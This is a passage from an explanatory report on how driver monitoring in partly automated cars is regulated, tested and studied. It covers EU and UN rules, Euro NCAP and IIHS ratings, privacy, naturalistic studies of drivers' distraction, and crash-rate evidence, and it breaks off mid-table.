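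The system's sensitivity, averaged across participants, must be above 40% in a simulator, or at least 35% on an open road. A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of the drowsy episodes. The Commission set the thresholds this low because it considered the technology immature and wanted an attainable target.

A carmaker can show statistically that sensitivity is above 20% for 95% of participants, instead of using the average. The Commission prefers this option because it protects drivers for whom the system works poorly, but lets the carmaker choose.

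Ten people are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If each contributes one drowsy episode in a simulator, the system must detect at least five of the ten to pass. A system with a true sensitivity of 30% would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would fail about 38% of the time.

The rule defines false alarms and requires carmakers to avoid or minimise errors, but it sets no limit on false alarms, and neither pass mark takes them into account. A device that chimed every five minutes would breach the general requirement but still score 100% for sensitivity.

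Carmakers may replace the KSS with another measure, such as EEG, PERCLOS or the judgement of at least three sleep experts watching video, if they can show that it matches the KSS threshold. The test could become circular if a camera system calculates PERCLOS and the carmaker also uses PERCLOS as the ground truth, because a good score would then mainly show that the camera measures eyelid closure correctly.

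The technical service reviews the carmaker's results and may ask for the raw data. It also runs at least one test in the car, but the carmaker designs that test. The car passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the technical service can repeat a failed test twice.

None of this shows that the system works during partial automation. The rule recommends monitoring steering or lane position, but neither is informative about the driver when lane centring is steering the car. The rule also lets the carmaker define situations in which the system switches off.

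### The EU distraction test

The distraction rule covers the region more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and up to 55 degrees to either side of straight ahead. It excludes the windows and a 10-degree margin around them, though a carmaker may choose to cover more.

At a distance of 70 centimetres, 30 degrees down is about 40 centimetres below the driver's eyes, so a high dashboard screen centred 30 centimetres below eye level would fall outside the tested region. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, Mütze (2024) called systems that meet only the minimum "virtually useless" because they ignore looks at dashboard screens and at phones mounted nearby. This criticism is fair for cars with high screens but too strong for cars with low ones, because the test includes the infotainment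 display and the instruments when they fall within the region.

The technical service needs only one test driver, who looks at up to 14 kinds of location, including each knee, the lap, the glove box, the gear lever and the infotainment display. The driver looks at each location once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, on a track or in simulated conditions. Before each look, the system must have rated the driver as not distracted for at least 15 seconds. The driver stares at the target until the warning comes or is at least 3 seconds late. The test allows half a second for measurement error, so at the higher speed a warning after 4 seconds still passes.

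If the system misses a look, the technical service repeats it up to twice, and the car fails only if the system misses both repeats. A system that randomly missed one long look in five would have a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row, so the car would pass all 28 combinations of place and speed about 80% of the time. The test is much better at catching a consistent fault, such as a camera that never detects a look at the driver's left knee.

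The test is poor at revealing differences between drivers because, by default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache, and sits with their eyes close to the position the designers assumed. The carmaker has to cover everyone else in its own documents, where it must describe repeated tests with human drivers, list the participants' demographics, and show that the system works for "a representative part of the driving population". The European Commission sets no minimum number of participants and no required accuracy for any group.

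Drivers can switch off the warnings, the whole system or both, depending on what the carmaker offers. Whatever they switch off comes back on the next time they start the car. The carmaker may have the system switch itself off during partial automation, when a separate UN rule governs monitoring.

### The UN regulations

Many countries outside the EU base their vehicle rules on regulations agreed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In March 2026, its member countries adopted UN versions of both EU rules by 35 votes to 0. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, records the votes in *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* and *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. The new rules, UN Regulations 182 and 183, were expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

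Level 2 cars come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024 and calls them cars with "driver control assistance systems". The older UN Regulation 79 required only a check for hands on the wheel. Mütze calculates that a driver could let go for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the assistance switched off.

Regulation 171 requires monitoring of both hands and eyes. In its original version, a car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The slowest sequence the regulation allows for eyes is as follows.

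| Time since the driver looked away | Latest required response | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road | 156 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 250 m |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control | 407 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 563 m |

Before the vote, Mütze argued for a first limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances longer than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He also objected to the reasoning behind the 5-second figure, which was reached by simply adding the EU distraction rule's normal limit of 3.5 seconds to the extra 1.5 seconds allowed in difficult conditions.

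These minimum settings closely match those of the Ford in the San Antonio crash. As in that car, a look at the road of only 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention. However, carmakers must also deal with repeated short looks away, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road. The regulation gives no figure for this, so the approval authority must judge whether a carmaker's method is good enough. Looks at the dashboard count as looks away, a change that ETSC proposed.

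The regulation also requires a lockout, but only when the driver's inattention has led the car to start more than one emergency stop. The car must then prevent the driver from reactivating the assistance for the rest of the trip.

To approve a car, the authority audits the carmaker's safety documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The carmaker must then monitor how the system performs in use. These checks cover more than a single gaze test, but they cannot show that drivers are thinking about the road. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

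The first revision of UN Regulation No. 171 lets a car start manoeuvres itself and omit requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). It entered into force on 26 September 2025, according to the Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). In January 2026 a UN working group backed a second revision and sent it for a vote that June. ETSC objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the new rules would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, while relying on a check that the driver is looking ahead.

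GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that some governments also had doubts. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring in the second revision but worried that the other changes brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. China, which was drafting its own national standard for such systems, asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each revision was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety faults. That explains why the revisions came so quickly, but it doesn't show that the earlier versions were safe.

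### Euro NCAP's points

Euro NCAP has no legal power, but its tests require more than the law does. Under version 1.2 of its protocol, from July 2026, a car can earn up to 25 points for driver monitoring.

| Driver state | Points | How the laboratory checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 5 | A test driver looks at a random selection of places |
| Repeated short looks away | 5 | The same, following the pattern the carmaker declares |
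| Phone use | 5 | The same, with phone positions |
| Drowsiness | 2 | Mainly from the carmaker's documents |
| Alcohol, drugs and other impairment | 2 | Mainly from the carmaker's documents |
| Microsleep | 2 | The driver closes their eyes for up to 4 seconds |
| Sleep | 2 | The driver closes their eyes for up to 7 seconds |
| Unresponsiveness | 2 | The driver keeps their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or looks at their lap for at least 14 |

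Of the 25 points, 7.5 are for warnings and 17.5 are for what the car does by itself, such as braking earlier for a distracted driver or stopping for an unresponsive one. This split is sensible because the car's actions can help even when a driver ignores the warning.

Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Lizard movements are harder to detect for a system that relies on head pose. To score for a movement type, the system must cover every gaze location on Euro NCAP's list for that type.

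The system also has to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, of both sexes, with any skin tone, and from roughly the smallest women to the largest men. It must handle eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, light levels from night to full daylight, and drivers with beards or face masks. If the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a cap, the system is allowed to stop working as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. These requirements cover a far wider range of drivers and conditions than the EU's spot test, and they directly address the kinds of bias that audits have found.

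But most of the evidence for that range comes from the carmaker. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the carmaker to submit a dossier at least two months before testing, and the laboratory then spot-checks parts of it. Euro NCAP randomly chooses at least half of the claimed places for each movement type, leaving out driving-related looks such as mirror checks. It also picks a cap, close-fitting hat, dark sunglasses or face mask for the driver to wear in each test. The carmaker cannot know in advance which combinations will be tested, so exaggerated claims are risky.

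The warning tests are still much easier than ordinary driving. The car travels in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h, in dry weather, and never towards or away from direct sun. Having a driver close their eyes on command shows only that the system can time a closure. Euro NCAP has no standard test for drowsiness or alcohol, although it reserves the right to check the carmaker's claims. Researchers find these states hardest to detect, so the four points for them deserve less trust than the rest.

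Euro NCAP also checks for false alarms, which neither EU test does. During a drive on public roads, the test driver notes every irrelevant alert, such as a distraction warning while looking at the road. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This discourages carmakers from earning points with an oversensitive system, but the procedure does not define "serious" or set a minimum length for the drive. A system averaging one false alarm every ten hours would have about a three in four chance of completing a three-hour drive without one.

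### A separate grade for assisted driving

The star rating mostly describes a car that a person is driving. For partial automation, Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out a separate grade, which does not count towards the stars. It has three scores, each out of 100. Vehicle assistance measures how well the car steers and controls its speed, driver engagement measures how well it keeps the driver involved, and safety backup covers failures and emergencies. The total is:

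grade score = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup. To guard against automation complacency, the formula adds the backup score to the lower of the other two, so the total is 60 + 80 = 140, which earns "Good". Better steering would not raise the total, but raising engagement to 80 would bring it to 160 and the grade to "Very Good".

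Monitoring accounts for only 25 of the 100 engagement points. The rest depend on how clearly the car shows what it is doing, how easily the driver can steer against it, and what the carmaker tells customers. A system gets 10 points if its name includes "assist" and none if it includes "auto" or "pilot". A car could in theory score 75 for engagement without any monitoring. Euro NCAP discourages this through the star rating. To get any monitoring points there, a car that offers assisted driving must earn at least half of the marks for monitoring, and at least half of those for sharing control, in the separate grade.

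The grade also lets a car wait longer before warning a driver who is using the automation. A normal limit of 3 seconds for a single look away may rise to 4.5, provided that the stricter limit returns in at least some demanding conditions, such as complex traffic. This reduces unnecessary warnings on an empty motorway, but it relaxes supervision while the automation is on, when drivers look away more. A car can earn four extra points by locking the driver out of the automation after about three distractions within 30 minutes. The total for distraction is capped at 20, so a carmaker can also get full marks without a lockout.

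### The United States

No federal safety standard specifies how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver. The NTSB's request for one does not bind NHTSA, and the rule on impaired driving is still overdue. At the end of 2026, a carmaker could therefore legally sell a Level 2 car in the US with little more than a torque sensor to monitor the driver.

US oversight is stronger once cars are on the road. ETSC points out that carmakers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls, while the EU has no central agency that does this. The European approach can stop a poor system before anyone buys it, but US regulators are more likely to notice a system that passes the tests and then fails in use.

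The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in partly automated cars. For a good rating, a system should check both the driver's gaze and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. Its alerts should use more than one kind of signal and get stronger quickly. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow down and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

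IIHS also expects the driver to start or confirm every automatic lane change, while the UN rules are moving away from that requirement. It also expects the automation not to work when automatic emergency braking is off. In the Fords that the NTSB investigated, the automation could still work with emergency braking off.

In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS tested 14 systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable (the Teammate system in a Lexus) and none good. The ratings apply only to the cars and software tested, and a carmaker can change alert timing with an update, so a buyer in 2026 should check which version a rating covers.

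### Cameras and privacy

A camera that films the driver's face on every journey could also record passengers, an argument, signs of illness or a driver in tears. Drivers may reasonably worry that the carmaker, an insurer, an employer, the police or a hacker could get hold of the recordings.

Under both EU rules, the system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, must work within a "closed loop", and must comply with EU data protection law. The drowsiness rule bans the use of biometric information, including facial recognition, in normal operation. The later distraction rule explicitly allows cameras but forbids the system from using them to identify anyone.

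The usual way to meet these limits is to process the images in the car. A computer analyses each image and then overwrites it, keeping only results such as a gaze direction or a count of seconds. If the car really works this way, there is no video to steal, sell or hand over, which removes most of the objection to being filmed.

It does not deal with the results themselves, such as a note that the driver was drowsy at 2 am, which an insurer might value as much as a video. The distraction rule bans identification only by the distraction system. If the car uses the same camera to recognise its owner and adjust the seat, general data protection law covers that function instead.

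Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a carmaker keeps its privacy promises. The distraction rule requires the technical service to confirm that a car meets all the technical requirements, including those on privacy. But the spot test does not check what data the car stores or sends, and the list of documents required for approval does not include a description of it. A carmaker also has some freedom to decide which data the system "needs". An independent inspection of the car's memory and network traffic would be better evidence than a privacy policy.

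Strict limits on storage harm safety because they leave crash investigators with less evidence. In the Philadelphia crash, a saved cabin picture provided the evidence of a phone. In the San Antonio crash, gaps in the saved gaze data left investigators unsure where the driver was looking. A reasonable compromise is for the car to hold the last 30 seconds of data in memory, overwrite it continually, and save it only after a crash.

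The ban on identifying drivers also makes personal calibration harder. A system can adjust to a driver's eyes at the start of each trip, and the distraction rule allows up to a minute of driving for this. But it cannot use the driver's face to retrieve the previous day's calibration. Drivers could instead choose a profile from a menu, if they remember to change it when someone else drives.

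## Measuring whether warnings change what drivers do

A car can pass all of these tests without making its driver more attentive. The tests mostly check that a warning comes when someone looks away as instructed, but the drivers who need warnings look away without being told to. To learn how warnings affect behaviour, researchers have to observe these drivers, preferably for long enough that the drivers get used to the car.

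### Simulators, test tracks and daily driving

In a simulator, researchers can confront every participant with the same sudden obstacle and count how many brake in time. They can assign people to different warning systems at random, so any difference in behaviour probably comes from the warnings. But nobody can get hurt, and an hour in a laboratory is too short for habits to form. A test track adds a real car and some risk. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites track experiments in which some drivers ignored the road long enough to trigger the car's emergency measures.

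In a naturalistic study, researchers fit cameras and recorders to cars and let people drive them as usual, often for weeks, so drivers use their phones and get bored as they normally would. The main weakness is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on. They may do so on easy roads, or because they want to send a message, so differences between driving with and without automation can partly reflect different roads and intentions.

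Researchers also have to choose what to measure:

- **Glance length** is closely related to crash risk, but annotators need a clear view of the eyes. Mueller and colleagues had no usable gaze data for about a third of the mildest alerts they studied, partly because of darkness and sunglasses.
- **Secondary tasks**, such as eating or handling a phone, are easier to see on video. However, a driver can hold a phone while watching the road.
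- **Hands on the wheel** are easy to record but reveal little about attention.
- **Response to a hazard** is the most relevant outcome, but hazards are so rare on real roads that researchers usually have to stage them.

### How attention differs when the car steers

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied 29 people in the Boston area who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A camera above the driver recorded hands and activities, but not gaze. The analysis covered about 8,620 miles on motorways and similar roads.

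Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study without the researchers asking, so the researchers split the drivers into group A (before the updates), group B (between them) and group C (after both). The table, based on the preprint *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

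| Group and weeks | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Odds ratio (95% range) | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) | 18.0 |
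| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) | 7.9 |

The odds of an activity are the share of time with it divided by the share without it. The odds ratio is the odds under Pilot Assist divided by the odds in manual driving, so 1 means no difference. If the range includes 1, chance could explain the result. The range excludes 1 in only two of the six comparisons.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist, though for groups A and B this was true only in the second two weeks. Weighted by hours, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time on such activities over the whole month, compared with 14% of its manual driving time. Group B's rise is based on very little driving, since its ten people used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes in those second two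 weeks and were busy with something else for about nine of those minutes.

Group C provides far more data. Its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, mostly holding a phone or using the car's own controls, and they could do some of this while watching the road. They manipulated a phone, for example to text, for less than 1% of the time.

IIHS's earlier analysis, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers who were used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually. That study used an earlier version of group A's data, so it does not independently confirm the newer analysis. There, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time in the second fortnight and 0.6% of its manual driving, while group B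 almost never took both hands off.

Other naturalistic studies are larger. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people borrowed cars for four weeks each and drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with steering and speed control both active. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysed two naturalistic studies and found that drivers with experience of automation were almost twice as likely to do distracting things while it was active. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four datasets in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* and found that drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off.

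Drowsiness may follow the same pattern. In one of two datasets, AAA (2020), the American motoring organisation, reported signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the periods with both systems active and 3.4% of those with neither active. Automation may make drivers sleepy, but tired drivers may also be more likely to switch it on.

A study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) seems to conflict with the other studies. It used a detection response task, in which slow reactions to a repeated signal suggest a high workload, to test drivers before and after a period of everyday use. The results suggested a higher workload under Level 2. This need not contradict the other studies, because people may work hard at watching the car on a supervised test drive and still pick up a phone when they drive alone.

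Drivers probably do more secondary tasks under partial automation once they are used to it. The size of the increase is uncertain, and so is how much of it the automation causes.

### What reminders did in Tesla and Volvo cars

Mueller and colleagues studied the warnings given to 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation before. The participants drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings.

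Autopilot relied on a torque sensor at the time. Its first reminder was silent and showed a small picture of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light on the central display. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added a tone and then more tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. About 98% of reminders ended at the silent stage.

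These silent reminders modestly increased the time drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a reminder and 35% of the ten seconds after it. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Looks at the road and mirrors fell from 77% of the time before a reminder to 56% during it, while looks at the display rose from 12% to 32%. Afterwards, road and mirror looks returned to 74%, so drivers did not watch the road more once the reminder ended.

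In the Volvo study, the second update strengthened the reminders by adding a picture of hands on a wheel, a colour change from amber to red, and tones that became more urgent. Group C drove with these reminders and was the most distracted group. The researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained drivers, so this result doesn't show that the stronger reminders increased distraction. Group C's members drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation.

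The stronger reminders may still have shortened the periods when drivers took their hands off the wheel. In the second fortnight, group C's hands-off spells with Pilot Assist averaged about 4 seconds, compared with 11 for group A. Volvo told the researchers that shorter spells fitted its intentions. But the updates also let drivers steer more without switching off lane centring, which could explain part of the difference.

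Neither study compared camera-based with torque-based reminders. The American Automobile Association's test of both types measured only how well they detected inattention, not what owners learn to do over a month. A fair comparison would use one model of car, randomly assign each driver to one type of monitoring, and measure drivers' attention with a separate eye tracker.

### More attentive, or better at satisfying the system?

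The Tesla drivers' reminders became shorter after the first week, and escalations became rarer over the month. The drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learned to respond just long enough to stop each reminder before returning to what they were doing. Only some measurements would differ between these two cases.

| Measure | If drivers become more attentive | If they learn to satisfy the system | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
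|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a silent reminder | Falls | Falls | 3.45 to 3.08 seconds |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Fall | Fall | 4.2 to 1.5 |
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Fall | Stay level or rise | 262 to 331 |
| Time until hands leave the wheel again | Rises | Falls | 1.09 seconds shorter |
| Looks away from the road and display, around silent reminders | Fall | Stay level or rise | Up 9 percentage points |
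| Other activities around silent reminders | Fall | Stay level or rise | Up 9 percentage points |
| Attention during the rest of the trip | Rises | Stays level or falls | Not measured |

When a reminder began with both hands off the wheel, drivers were no faster to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) than in week 1 (2.77 seconds), so the reminders probably became shorter for another reason. In week 1, 80% of reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so many drivers may have been learning how hard to nudge it.

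This learning could also make drivers look less attentive than they were. Once attentive drivers know how to avoid triggering reminders, the remaining reminders will cluster in inattentive moments, and behaviour around them will look worse even if the whole trip is no worse. But that cannot explain the whole change, because drivers also let go of the wheel more often for long enough to trigger a reminder. By week 4, only 43% of reminders began with a hand on the wheel. Combined with the rates in the table, this means that reminders with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

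The evidence on hands favours the explanation that drivers learned to satisfy the system. The evidence on eyes is weaker, because the researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. If drivers averaged 60 mph, those periods would make up about an eighth of the driving. The study also had no group without reminders, so some of the changes may reflect growing familiarity with the car.

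The drop in escalations could still be a benefit, since one lapse of 20 seconds is probably worse than several lapses of 5 seconds. But IIHS notes that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of engagement between them have little value.

A better study would record gaze throughout each trip and measure how long drivers watch the road after a reminder before looking away again. It could also randomly vary the interval before reminders. Drivers who had learned how long they could look away would then trigger more escalations, while attentive drivers would hardly be affected. The most direct test would stage a hazard without a prior alert, on a track or in a simulator, after drivers had used the system for a month. If reminders had made them more attentive, they should notice the hazard sooner than drivers who had received no reminders.

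### Nuisance alerts, trust and switching off

Reminders based on the torque sensor were a poor way to teach drivers what attention means, because drivers could stop them without looking at the road. Before 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers could stop a reminder by turning a scroll wheel, and in 3% of cases they nudged the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

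Lockouts may be more persuasive than reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller and colleagues cite survey evidence that regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lockouts. The Tesla drivers had nine lockouts in the first week and one in the fourth, and the researchers conclude that lockouts deter misuse. That is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Nine lockouts had usable video of the driver's hands, and in eight of those the driver was already touching the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may have been distracted, and others may have missed a silent icon.

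Trust in the automation can also encourage distraction. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving when the system was on.

The best figures on how many drivers switch monitoring off come from Cox, Teoh and Cicchino's survey of Subaru owners. Subaru's camera system also works in ordinary driving. Only 4% had switched it off in their personal settings, mainly because it gave too many alerts and annoyed them, and 87% drove with it on most or all of the time. Nearly two-thirds of users said it made them safer drivers.

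Some alerts that owners considered false were probably correct. Asked what they were doing when they got an alert but did not feel distracted, 37% mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, and another 52% mentioned changing lanes. Subaru's system suppresses distraction alerts while the indicator is on, so some of these drivers may not have signalled. A carmaker could reduce this annoyance by explaining what triggers an alert, without making the system less sensitive.

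Drowsiness alerts were less credible. Of the owners who had received one in the previous month, 81% said the system had alerted them when they were not drowsy, and 12% said they had been about to fall asleep.

These figures may be too favourable. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, most of them men and most over 60. Owners who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer it. The results also may not apply to partial automation, where drivers look away more and could get more alerts.

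### Keeping drivers involved through steering

Cooperative steering is meant to prevent disengagement rather than correct it. The lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, so the driver can move away from a lorry without switching the automation off. In a non-cooperative system, the same movement stops the lane centring. The non-cooperative design makes it clearer who is steering, but drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time.

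Having hands on the wheel should also help in an emergency. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which drivers who were already holding the wheel corrected the steering sooner and with smaller movements.

For their own study, they surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. About half had cooperative systems from Ford or Nissan, and the rest had non-cooperative systems from General Motors or Tesla. The owners watched videos of a clear road, a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line, and the same pickup swerving in and out of its lane, then said what they would do in each case.

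| Owners of cooperative systems, compared with the others | Clear road | Pickup near the line | Swerving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep both hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

These results, from IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), suggest that design influences habits. Each half of the sample included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But with only two carmakers on each side, the gap could reflect the kinds of people who buy each brand. Most owners in every group believed that their system was cooperative, so any effect must come mainly from experience at the wheel rather than from understanding the design.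 People who say they would take the wheel also may not do so in time.

Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, of the steering-system maker JTEKT, take the idea further in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*. In their design, lane centring helps only while the driver is steering, much as power steering does. It switches off when the car is well centred and the driver applies no force to the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car will eventually drift, and a separate lane-keeping function then stops it from leaving its lane.

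They measured engagement as the mechanical power that the driver puts into the wheel:

power = torque × turning speed of the wheel

The power a driver puts into the steering wheel is positive when the driver turns the wheel and negative when the wheel moves the driver's arms. Six people drove a kilometre of straight road at 50 km/h, three times in each mode. They put more power into the wheel with the new design than with ordinary lane centring, but less than in manual driving.

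That result follows almost directly from the design, because the system makes drivers do part of the steering. Participants were also told to keep their hands on the wheel, so the experiment did not test whether they would choose to. Steering does not keep people's eyes on the road, however. The Volvo drivers in group C spent 15% to 19% of their manual driving time on other activities, even though they were doing all the steering. A car that shares the steering may therefore still need driver monitoring, although Fuchs and colleagues question whether it would.

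Cooperative steering therefore looks like a useful addition to camera monitoring, but a poor replacement for it.

### NHTSA's planned experiments

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) describes a planned study of driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. In online focus groups, 144 people will discuss how they use monitoring systems and how they get around them. Another 120 people will each drive a Level 2 car around Phoenix, Arizona, for 55 minutes while an eye tracker records their gaze. They will also answer questions about risky driving, trust, and how well they understand the system.

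The study still needed approval in spring 2026. NHTSA announced that it would submit the plan to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves such data collection. The deadline for comments was 11 May, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Feedback on Driver Monitoring System Study Forms* (2026). The drives could show where people look while different systems monitor them, but a single hour with an eye tracker is unlikely to reveal habits like those the Tesla drivers developed over a month.

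A separate experiment will test contextual monitoring, which tracks the road as well as the driver. A conventional system might warn about any long look away, while a contextual one could warn sooner if the driver has not looked at a hazard ahead. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a proposal published in June, the prototype will combine gaze, heart-rate variability, the car's movements and the time to a possible collision.

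Forty-eight people will drive in a simulator with either the contextual system or a conventional one. Each will complete four ten-minute motorway drives while reading strings of numbers aloud from a tablet. The last drive ends with a hazard, such as an obstacle that suddenly comes into view, and the driver must act to avoid a crash. Participants will also rate how useful, annoying and accurate the warnings are. Both groups will hear the same description of their system beforehand, so different expectations should not bias the ratings.

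This design can separate the effect of the warnings from other influences better than the Volvo and Tesla studies. But the sample is small for counting crashes. If 12 of 24 people crashed with the conventional system and 6 of 24 crashed with the contextual one, the difference would not be statistically significant. Reaction times would be more informative. The prototype also uses lane position, which reveals little about the driver when lane centring is on.

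Longer studies may answer some questions the month-long ones left open. Lucaites describes an NHTSA project to record 144 drivers of Level 2 cars at three sites for up to 18 months. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a similar project with more than 230 drivers, which will examine whether people switch the automation on when they are getting sleepy or about to do something distracting. If they do, part of the extra distraction in earlier studies came from what drivers already planned to do rather than from the automation.

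## Measuring whether monitoring prevents crashes

Drivers who watch the road more carefully won't necessarily crash less often, because the extra attention may come when nothing is happening, or the car may already brake for most of the hazards they would have missed. Crash records are the most direct test of whether monitoring prevents crashes, but people who cite them often confuse three questions.

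| Question | Comparison that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does partial automation lower crash rates? | Cars with and without it that have the same crash-avoidance features |
| Does monitoring lower crash rates when people drive manually? | Manually driven vehicles with and without monitoring |
| Does monitoring lower crash rates under partial automation? | Partly automated cars with stronger and weaker monitoring |

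Answering one question does not answer the others. If partly automated cars turned out to crash less, for example, the reduction might be due entirely to the automation rather than the monitoring.

### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

The most careful evidence comes from two studies of the same cars. Both studies covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with the ProPILOT Assist system, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so neither study tested camera monitoring.

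The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analysed insurance claims in 2021, and IIHS (2024) summarised the results. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with both warning and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centring made no significant difference.

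BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, so the 25% figure may not be due to adaptive cruise control alone. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds, while the radar-only version worked only up to 35 mph. Claims data also include many low-speed bumps that partial automation could not have prevented, and these could hide a benefit on fast roads.

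In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only the crashes that partial automation might prevent, those in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

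The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature. The rate ratio is the first group's crash rate divided by the second group's, so 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile. The 95% range is in brackets.

| Cars and crash type | Rate ratio on motorways | Rate ratio on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
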